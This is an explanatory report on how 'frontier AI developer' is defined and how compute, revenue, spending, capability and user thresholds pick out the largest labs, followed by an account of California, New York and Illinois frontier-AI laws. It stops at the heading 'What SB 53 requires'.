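# Frontier AI developers and the rules aimed at the largest labs

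## What is a frontier AI developer, and which companies are meant?

A frontier AI developer is an organization that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Membership changes because the best models of one year are often ordinary the next, so a company that stops training new ones soon drops out. Politicians and journalists usually use the phrase to mean OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. No agreed definition produces exactly that list, and which companies the label covers matters in practice because lawmakers now attach duties to it.

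### Models, training and weights

All five companies build foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data so that people can adapt them to many tasks. The same model may draft a contract, write software and explain a blood test. It consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses those numbers to turn an input into an output.

Training sets the values of a model's parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the model is given some text and predicts what comes next. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words or word fragments (tokens). Later stages refine the model. In one of them, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make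 whatever led to success more likely.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations all this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for pre-training is six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Lawmakers like this number because a developer can work it out in advance. The legal threshold is 10^25 FLOP in Europe and 10^26 in some American states. But training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of the leading AI companies, points out that pre-training now accounts for less of a model's ability than it used to. Reinforcement learning and the computing power a model uses while answering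 have become more important.

Developers also differ in what they do with the finished file. A company with closed weights keeps it on servers under its own control and sells access, so it can watch how customers use the model, change it or withdraw it. A company that releases an open-weight model publishes the parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can download them, run the model and train it further without the developer. There is no recalling it afterwards. (Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source: the training data and code often stay private.)

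### Two definitions of the frontier

At the first international AI safety summit, in 2023, governments adopted *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The declaration applies the term "frontier" to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrow systems that could cause harm. The governments did not specify how close a model must come to the most advanced ones to qualify, or how long it continues to qualify.

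The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that leading developers founded in 2023 and fund through membership fees. To decide who may join, it defines a frontier model in *Our mission* as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum says it made this definition broader than the current state of the art to include more companies with something to contribute. According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), a firm must also show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy such models at scale.

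Brundage and colleagues similarly count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best in existence, judged by its scores on a wide range of general tests. They consider their definition close to the Forum's, the main difference being that theirs includes systems as well as models. A system is the model plus the software around it, such as tools that let it search the web or run programs.

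Because of that difference, the two definitions can classify the same company differently. Suppose a broad test suite yields scores from 0 to 100, and the best model today scores 80. A year ago, the highest score for any model or system was 60, achieved by a model that has been on general sale ever since. A hypothetical company, Harbor, trains a model that scores 55. Harbor then adds software that lets the model look things up, run code and check its own work, and the finished product scores 70. The Forum's definition considers the model's score of 55, which does not beat 60, so Harbor has no frontier model. The definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* considers the product's score of 70, which is well above the state of the art a year ago, so Harbor is a frontier developer.

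A company can also meet the Forum's definition but not the other one. Suppose that a year ago the best widely deployed model scored 60, while a rival already had a model scoring 65 but offered it only to a few chosen customers. A company whose model scores 62 today passes the Forum's test, because the stronger model was never widely deployed. Read literally, the other definition excludes this company, because the state of the art passed 62 more than a year ago. Brundage and colleagues expect that developers may keep some dangerous systems in-house or restrict them to certain customers, which makes a case like this more plausible.

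The Forum also allows a general-purpose model with unremarkable general scores to qualify through "high-risk capability assessments", which test for dangerous skills such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues rely on general benchmarks alone. They concede that their definition would exclude a model with dangerous skills in one area but poor general scores, and they suggest that auditors might cover it with a separate threshold.

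Brundage and colleagues define developers to include companies that train models from scratch and companies that significantly extend what an existing model can do, either by training a frontier model further or by adding major new features around it. They exclude companies that only build a product on someone else's model. In their terms, a bank that puts a chatbot on its website is a deployer, and so is a cloud company that only hosts a service where customers adjust models themselves.

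Both definitions rest on capability, which has the advantage of being closer to the risk than money or computing power. But nobody can know in advance whether a model will qualify. A regulator would have to pick the benchmarks, and a company could qualify because of something a competitor did or failed to do. The range of capability covered by the one-year window also depends on the pace of progress. If progress slows, last year's best model is nearly as good as this year's, so only systems very near the top still qualify. Faster progress widens the range and brings in more developers. Brundage and colleagues accept these problems and note that laws more often use computing power, revenue or spending, which are cruder but easier to administer.

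### The five usual companies

The amount of public information about these companies varies widely, especially on revenue. Anthropic's revenue is the clearest because the company went public in November 2026 and had to disclose its finances. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives the figures from the amended prospectus: $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the nine months to September 30, 2026. An older figure of $16.3 billion, still in circulation, covers only the first half of 2026. Nolan (2026) took it from the first public version of the prospectus in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. These figures are reliable because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors, although the quarterly figures in a prospectus are not normally fully audited.

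Alphabet, Google's parent, and Alibaba publish audited annual accounts, but these cover each group as a whole. Alphabet's revenue comes mostly from advertising and Alibaba's from online retail, so readers can learn very little about either company's AI business from the totals.

OpenAI's revenue figures are less certain. Most of the public ones are annualized, meaning one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which for a fast-growing company is well above what it earned over the past year. In November 2025, chief executive Sam Altman forecast that OpenAI's annualized revenue would be above $20 billion at the end of that year. That forecast is now a year old. DeepSeek, a private company, has published no comparable accounts.

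| Company | Seat | Ownership | Main model family | Revenue, and how firm | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation; Microsoft held about 27% after the restructuring of October 2025 | GPT | Above $20 billion annualized, expected for the end of 2025; an executive's forecast, soft and dated | Closed, apart from the smaller gpt-oss models |
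| Google | Mountain View, California; its AI unit, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed company | Gemini | Above $400 billion for Alphabet in 2025; audited, whole group | Closed, apart from the smaller Gemma models |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | Listed public benefit corporation; the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote | Claude | $33.24 billion, January to September 2026; prospectus, via Mint | Closed |
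| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | Private; grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer under their shared founder, Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek | No published accounts | Open |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Qwen | About $137 billion in the year to March 2025; audited, whole group | Many open, some of the largest closed |

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against those of the people the company affects and against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. The seven founders, through a company they own, hold 50.1% of the votes on most other questions, so investors who bought shares on the stock exchange cannot outvote them. At the offer price, Amazon and Google each held a stake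 worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so Google is both a competitor of Anthropic and one of its largest shareholders.

The same filing suggests why the group is small. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Few companies can sign contracts of that size. DeepSeek is the standard counterexample, a much smaller company that became known for models trained on comparatively little computing power.

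### Why five?

Several other companies could fairly be added to the list. Meta, the owner of Facebook, built its reputation in AI on the open-weight Llama models. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer and publishes the weights of many of its models. In China, Moonshot of Beijing releases the open-weight Kimi models. Zhipu, also of Beijing and known abroad as Z.ai, makes the GLM models and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Tencent, the Shenzhen company behind the messaging service WeChat, develops the Hunyuan models.

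The usual five are therefore a convention, the companies named most often in arguments about safety rules, and they became prominent for different reasons. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have led on capability for years. DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, when its cheap and capable model startled investors, and Alibaba's Qwen models spread because many other developers build on them. Neither capability definition would reliably produce exactly this list. Whether DeepSeek and Alibaba pass a one-year test depends on how far they trail the American leaders, which varies by benchmark. If they do pass, it would be surprising if Moonshot or Zhipu never did. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating the membership as fixed even when it looks stable, because new developers can enter at any time.

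### Who appears on the official lists

Governments and other conveners have created their own lists by inviting companies to make commitments. The first large one dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks explaining how they assess and limit the most severe risks from their models. Twelve major developers later published one, according to a Frontier Model Forum text reproduced by the Longterm Wiki. The British government's list of the 16 includes companies from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and Canada as well as the United States. It includes one Chinese developer, Zhipu, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

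The second list is entirely American. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump in September 2026, covering internal controls and outside audits. Nvidia does train models, but its influence in the industry comes from making the chips that nearly everyone else uses to train theirs, so the list reflects influence over AI as much as model capability.

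The third list is harder to determine. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland, and after further confidential talks the ten Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence appeared on December 4. They state that AI should serve people and the environment and be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), the document also reserves for humans any decision to kill someone, convict them or deny them care, and calls for international agreement on red lines around bioweapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems. It has no enforcement and no reporting requirement.

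Reports conflict on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC and calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* reports only that the companies agreed to the principles. Freedom Bunker, also citing the BBC, reports that they agreed but that none formally signed, and that royal sources treated their part in the drafting and their attendance at the palace as a show of voluntary support.

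*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), published by the Ditchley Foundation, the charity that ran the talks and published the principles, describes participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and "other major technology companies" as contributors. It names no Chinese company, mentions no signature, and states that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. D'Cruz's *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (2026), written for the King's Foundation, which hosted the September meeting, likewise thanks those who attended and contributed. Unless a signed copy turns up, it is safest to say that these companies helped to write the principles and publicly support them.

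| Company | Seoul, May 2024 (the 16) | White House, September 2026 | Dumfries House, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Committed | Signed | Contributed |
| Meta, xAI | Committed | Signed | Not named |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Committed | No | Contributed |
| Nvidia | No | Signed | Contributed |
| Mistral | Committed | No | Not named |
| Zhipu | Committed | No | Not named |
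| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent | No | No | Not named |

Of the usual five companies, the three American ones appear in every column and the two Chinese ones in none. The hosts in London and Washington chose whom to invite, and the Washington guests were the heads of American companies meeting their own president, so the Chinese companies' absence is not evidence that they refused. Still, the voluntary promises that these governments and charities have collected from "the frontier" leave out the two Chinese developers people mention most often when they argue about it.

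## By what measure should a law pick out the largest developers?

A law that put the same duties on everyone who trains an AI model would bind students as well as OpenAI. So lawmakers draw a line, and the heavier duties apply only above it. Banking law works this way already: an American bank with $250 billion or more in assets gets closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, use that example to explain the purpose of a threshold. It spares organizations that could not bear the paperwork, and it directs a regulator's limited staff to the cases that most need them. (Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month in which he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models.)

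Any threshold will misclassify some developers, because risk rises gradually while a legal duty starts all at once. Which developers it misclassifies depends on what lawmakers choose to measure. The main candidates are training compute, revenue, research spending, measured capability and number of users. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting from the purpose of the rule. A law meant to protect start-ups might exempt companies with few employees, whereas one meant to prevent misuse should be based on what the models can do. They then ask how early the quantity can be known, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. An earlier New York rule on AI shows why outside checks matter. It let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and the result was widespread "null compliance", in which hardly any companies filed anything and outsiders could not tell which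 ones should have.

### Training compute

Most AI laws that have a threshold use training compute. As a formula, the rule of thumb for pre-training, six operations per parameter per token, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic for one parameter and one token. When the model makes a prediction, it multiplies by the parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

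The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In its technical report on V3, a model of December 2024, DeepSeek gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3's training compute is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. Using all 671 billion of its parameters in the calculation would give 6 × 10^25 operations, wrongly placing the model far above the European threshold.

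DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a 2026 model, comes much closer. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists 49 billion active parameters for V4-Pro and 13 billion for the smaller V4-Flash. DeepSeek says on its model page only that both were trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, but The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives separate figures of 33 trillion for Pro and 32 trillion for Flash. The formula then gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for V4-Pro and 2.5 × 10^24 for V4-Flash.

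V4-Pro's estimate is therefore 3% below 10^25, which is too close to tell whether the model crosses the threshold, because the formula is rough and covers only pre-training. Heim and Koessler note in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a recital in the EU AI Act suggests also counting fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. They put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute in most cases and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Adding 1% would leave V4-Pro below the threshold, while adding 14% would take it to 1.1 × 10^25.

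A newer DeepSeek model raises a more basic problem. V4.1-Flash uses either 8 or 16 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its base version performs about as well as V4-Pro's in the company's own tests. Even at 16 billion, it would have needed more than 100 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations, about three times as many as V4-Pro was trained on. If the test results hold up, DeepSeek matched a model near the threshold with one that is probably far below it.

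Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report, from spring 2025, lists 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion training tokens for the largest open version, which works out to about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

The leading American companies don't publish the number of parameters or training tokens for their flagship models. Meta was an exception in 2024, when its paper on Llama 3 gave 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest version. For most of the others, there are only outside estimates of training compute. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations. According to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released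 in February 2025.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Qwen3, largest open version (2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Too close to call | No |
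| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 2 × 10^25, estimate | Yes | No |
| Grok-3 (2025) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Above 10^26, estimate | Yes | Yes |
| Current OpenAI, Google and Anthropic flagships | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Very likely | Likely, unconfirmed |

One weakness of outside estimates is that they can assume compute and capability correlate, which critics of compute thresholds dispute. Epoch AI, for example, looked for models that might exceed 10^25 FLOP by checking which ones scored at least as well on tests as weaker models already known to exceed that threshold.

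### Is compute good enough for a first filter?

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using training compute. Developers can estimate it in advance, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the training data or the model's design. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold leaves small firms alone. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26. They also argue that the threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model.

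They would use compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look, since they do not claim that it measures danger. More compute reliably makes a model better at predicting text. Better prediction usually brings more capability, and more capability usually brings more risk, but neither link is exact, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. The developer would notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine most of the required safeguards.

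Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the Canadian developer Cohere, argued in a 2024 paper that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds would soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler answer that she overlooks the thresholds' limited purpose as a first filter, which can be crude. This answer is fair for harmless models above the threshold, since their developers lose only some time on tests, but it is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody looks at those again.

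How often that happens depends on what makes models capable, and this has changed since Heim and Koessler wrote. They expected any shift away from pre-training to be gradual. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which used reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering and did better the longer it ran. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) consider it almost certain that o1-mini would have escaped SB 1047, whose threshold was 10^26 operations. They also cite industry estimates that training after the pre-training stage had grown from about 1% of the training budget to between 10 and 20%. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raises a practical concern about the shift away from ever-larger pre-training runs, which it says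 made frontier AI fairly visible and predictable to regulators, who could track the chips and energy involved.

Distillation undermines the argument that cheating by using less compute leaves a company with a correspondingly weaker model. A company that trains its model on a rival's answers gains capability that the rival used compute to develop, so it needs less compute of its own.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that lawmakers can define training compute. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the compute that generated synthetic data, whether to count lost work twice when a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, and whether training ever ends if a model keeps learning while customers use it. Each question has several reasonable answers, and if two states choose different ones, the same model could be a frontier model in one state but not the other. Heim and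 Koessler would avoid many of these questions by counting only pre-training, but the figure would then leave out post-training, which has been growing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a partial fix, in which one model above the threshold can bring the whole company under the law, including its smaller models and its security practices. OpenAI's o1-mini would then be covered as long as OpenAI had trained another model above 10^26. A company whose models all stay below the threshold would still not be covered, and the figures given earlier suggest DeepSeek could be one.

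Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies' billing records could provide such a check today, but they do not cover a developer that trains in its own data centers, as Google does, and a customer can split a run between several providers. Counters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then about four more years to spread widely enough.

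Even good records leave a margin of error in estimates of training compute. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so V4-Pro's pre-training would take about 51,000 chip-weeks at that rate. Real runs are much less efficient, and Epoch assumes they reach between 20 and 60% of the peak. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and weeks could therefore be off by a factor of three. That is precise enough to distinguish 10^24 operations from 10^26, but not to settle a case like V4-Pro.

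### How many models will cross a fixed line?

Epoch's May 2025 study projected, in the middle of its three scenarios, that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. This projection is often repeated in the debate, and its first date is now only weeks away.

Epoch's researchers first projected the largest training run of each year from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. They then estimated the compute of the year's other models relative to that run, using the pattern they had observed since 2010. The middle scenario assumes that the compute of the largest run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, with a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030. If investment stalls, they project about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If it booms and spreads across more developers, they project about 80 and 528. A regulator could manage the low end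 of this range but not the high end.

The total also depends on how models are counted. Epoch included only "notable" models, such as those with record scores or heavy use, and it counted a model and its later variants once. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a single entry because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. A law that treated each variant as a new model would cover more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a separate forecast that draws mainly on Epoch's database, estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European line of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

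The growth occurs because the threshold stays fixed while the largest models use more compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, if current trends continue, models in 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest ones in 2025. Chips are also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of performance per dollar every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost of 10^26 FLOP would fall from their figure of $70 million to around $10 million by 2030, which many mid-sized companies could afford.

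Heim and Koessler see reasons to move the compute threshold in either direction. As compute gets cheaper, more small firms cross the threshold, which argues for raising it, and Ansari cites a recommendation to lift the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same capability every year, which argues for lowering it. Estimates of that progress range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At those rates, a developer could match a 2025 model trained with 10^26 FLOP five years later using between 2 × 10^22 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Raising the threshold as the leading models grow would keep the law focused on the largest developers, but it would stop covering models that were alarming a few years earlier. Lowering it to track a fixed level of danger would eventually cover a large part of the industry. Lawmakers have to decide which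 of these they want, and they cannot settle that with forecasts.

All these projections count models, not companies. Epoch left the number of developers for later work. Belfield expected regulation of this kind to concern only 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies, but also expected the threshold to rise over time.

### Revenue and research spending

Revenue indicates a company's ability to pay for compliance and, loosely, how widely people use its products. It is the easiest measure to check, since accountants and tax authorities already check it. The American state laws add it to a compute test to separate large frontier developers from the rest.

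Revenue alone would be a poor guide. It would include supermarkets and oil companies that have only experimented with AI, and it would miss a laboratory funded by investors rather than sales. Bommasani and colleagues advise against ordinary company-level measures for both reasons, and give DeepSeek as their example of a small organization with an influential model. Revenue can also lag behind a developer's importance. Anthropic earned more than seven times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. It was already well above any likely threshold, but a smaller company growing at that rate could become important before a test based on the previous year's revenue applied to it.

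Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to measure research spending. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. Budgets change more slowly than training methods, so lawmakers would have to revise a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold.

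Their main argument, though, is that once a law applies, it should regulate the company rather than its individual models. They compare AI companies to banks, where one failed internal process can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. A drug, by contrast, stays much the same after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve drugs one at a time. An AI company can let a spy steal a valuable training method, hire a saboteur or quietly abolish an internal safety check, and none of these is a property of any model. Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. The company would report regularly on what it has found across all its systems, and promptly when it makes a major decision that could add serious risk.

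They answer two objections. The first is that a developer might split its spending between subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. They reply that courts and bank regulators have long experience of looking through such structures, and that the trick would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. The second is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. They largely concede this point. They think society would still need special rules for the leaders, but admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else.

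*The California Report* appeared three weeks before their paper, but its warning about company-level measures still partly applies. The supermarket problem mostly disappears, because the test counts only spending on AI. The DeepSeek problem remains. Renting the chips for V4-Pro's pre-training would cost about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. DeepSeek's whole research budget must be many times that, since it also covers staff, failed experiments and later training, but it could still be far below $1 billion. The company publishes no accounts that would show whether it is.

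Research spending is also harder to audit than revenue. Listed companies report a total for research, but Google would have to decide how much of a shared data center counts as AI research. The sample statute applies to work aimed at models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company's lawyers could argue about that phrase for years, though Ball and Ramakrishnan call their wording illustrative.

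### Measured capability and number of users

A model's capability is the measure closest to what worries lawmakers. If they fear that a model will help someone attack a power grid, the natural test is whether it can. Bommasani and colleagues find this approach promising but doubt that enough trustworthy tests exist yet. Test scores also come too late to trigger strict security during training.

A worse problem, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that a developer would become subject to the law by discovering that its model is dangerous. This would give developers a reason not to look, and careless ones would escape the law. A score can also go out of date without any change to the model's parameters. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements made after training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model that passes a safety test in January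 could fail it in June because someone has given it better tools.

A law could use the number of users to estimate how many people a failure would affect. The EU already uses this measure for online platforms, which take on extra duties at 45 million monthly users in the Union, and the AI Act lets regulators consider a model's business users alongside its compute. A company can count its own accounts, but nobody can reliably count the users of an open-weight model, because people run their own copies. A threshold based on users would cover a popular, harmless homework helper but miss a powerful model that its developer keeps in-house or offers to a handful of customers. It also can't be used to assess a model before release.

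### Three invented firms

Suppose a supermarket chain, Larder, has $40 billion in revenue and spends $60 million a year on AI. It has trained a small model to answer shoppers' questions. The model has 3 billion parameters, and training it on 2 trillion tokens took 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Fifty million people use the model every month.

Tern is a start-up with 60 employees and $20 million in revenue. An investor lends it chips, and it trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its research costs $250 million a year. The model is among the best in the world, but only a few hundred companies have access so far.

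Minim, a lab with $300 million in revenue and a research budget of $150 million, buys access to Tern's model and collects a trillion tokens of its answers. Minim adds 4 trillion tokens of ordinary text and trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on both, using 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The new model nearly matches Tern's on general tests and has 20 million monthly users.

| Test | Larder | Tern | Minim |
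|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 | No | Yes | No |
| Compute above 10^26 | No | Yes | No |
| Revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | No |
| AI research above $1 billion | No | No | No |
| Capability within a year of the best | No | Yes | Yes |
| More than 45 million monthly users | Yes | No | No |
| Compute above 10^26 and revenue above $500 million | No | No | No |

The combined test in the last row, which is roughly the one the American state laws use to define large frontier developers, covers none of the three companies. That is plainly right for Larder. Tern would still count as a frontier developer under those laws, but not a large one, and whether that is a mistake depends on the purpose of the rule. Tern's sixty people may be unable to run a big compliance program, but that doesn't make their model less dangerous. Replacing "and" with "or" in the test would bring in Tern, but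 also Larder and its shopping assistant.

Minim is the hardest case. Counting the compute used to generate its synthetic data makes little difference. A model needs about two operations per active parameter to generate a token, so Tern's trillion tokens took 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which raises Minim's total to only 1.7 × 10^24. To put Minim over a compute threshold, a law would have to add the compute that Tern used to train its own model. But then a bank that fine-tunes a customer-service model on a few thousand of Tern's answers would also become a frontier developer, unless the law specified how much of another model's output a developer can use before that model's training compute counts. The capability test does cover Minim, but only once the model exists, and by then Minim may already have published the weights.

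## What do California, New York and Illinois require of the largest developers?

Three American states have passed laws specifically for developers of frontier models: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 (rewritten in March 2026) and Illinois in July 2026. All three laws rely mainly on disclosure. A large developer has to publish a plan for limiting catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. None of the laws requires a developer to get state approval before releasing a model.

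### SB 1047, the bill that failed

The three laws descend from SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Its requirements were far heavier than any since, though the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called them "not onerous", citing that training cost. According to the committee's later summary in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training began, keep the ability to shut the model down, and assess its risks under outside audit. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, fines could have reached 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for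 later ones, so the maximum fines for any covered model would have been at least $10 million and $30 million.

Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He also objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later does not really resolve this objection, since it uses the same compute threshold and reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue.

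### Whom SB 53 covers

That law is SB 53, also by Wiener, in force since January 1, 2026. The definitions below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a public database of AI laws. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training one, so the duties can start during the training run, before the model's capabilities are known. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

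An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Revenue from any business counts, so Google's total includes all of Alphabet's advertising revenue, and xAI's includes what SpaceX earns from rockets and satellites. A minority investor's revenue counts only if the investor has control, so a start-up can take a great deal of money from a very large company and still fall below the revenue threshold.

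The compute count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by counting only the original run. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier developer.

The rules are less clear when two companies share the work. Suppose one publishes the weights after the first 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds the remaining 3 × 10^25. The finished model exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power each company itself has used or intends to use, and neither used 10^26 operations. On this reading, neither has to report to California. A state lawyer could reply that the count for a model expressly includes the original run, whoever paid for it. That would have the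 odd result of also making a bank a frontier developer if it slightly adjusted a very large open-weight model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) at least reads New York's matching definition as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models.

Until July 2025, California's SB 53 covered every developer that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The Assembly committee then added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. The committee's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis (2025) lists the increase among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, but gives no calculation for the figure.

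The same round of changes created the lower tier. Under the July version, a developer below the revenue line would have had no duties, but the final law gives it a light set. A frontier developer with $50 million in revenue therefore has more to do than under the July version, and one with $300 million has less.

Most of the other changes favored developers. Lawmakers dropped an outside audit that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered. But they broadened one part of the definition of catastrophic risk, lowering the threshold from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50.

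### What SB 53 requires

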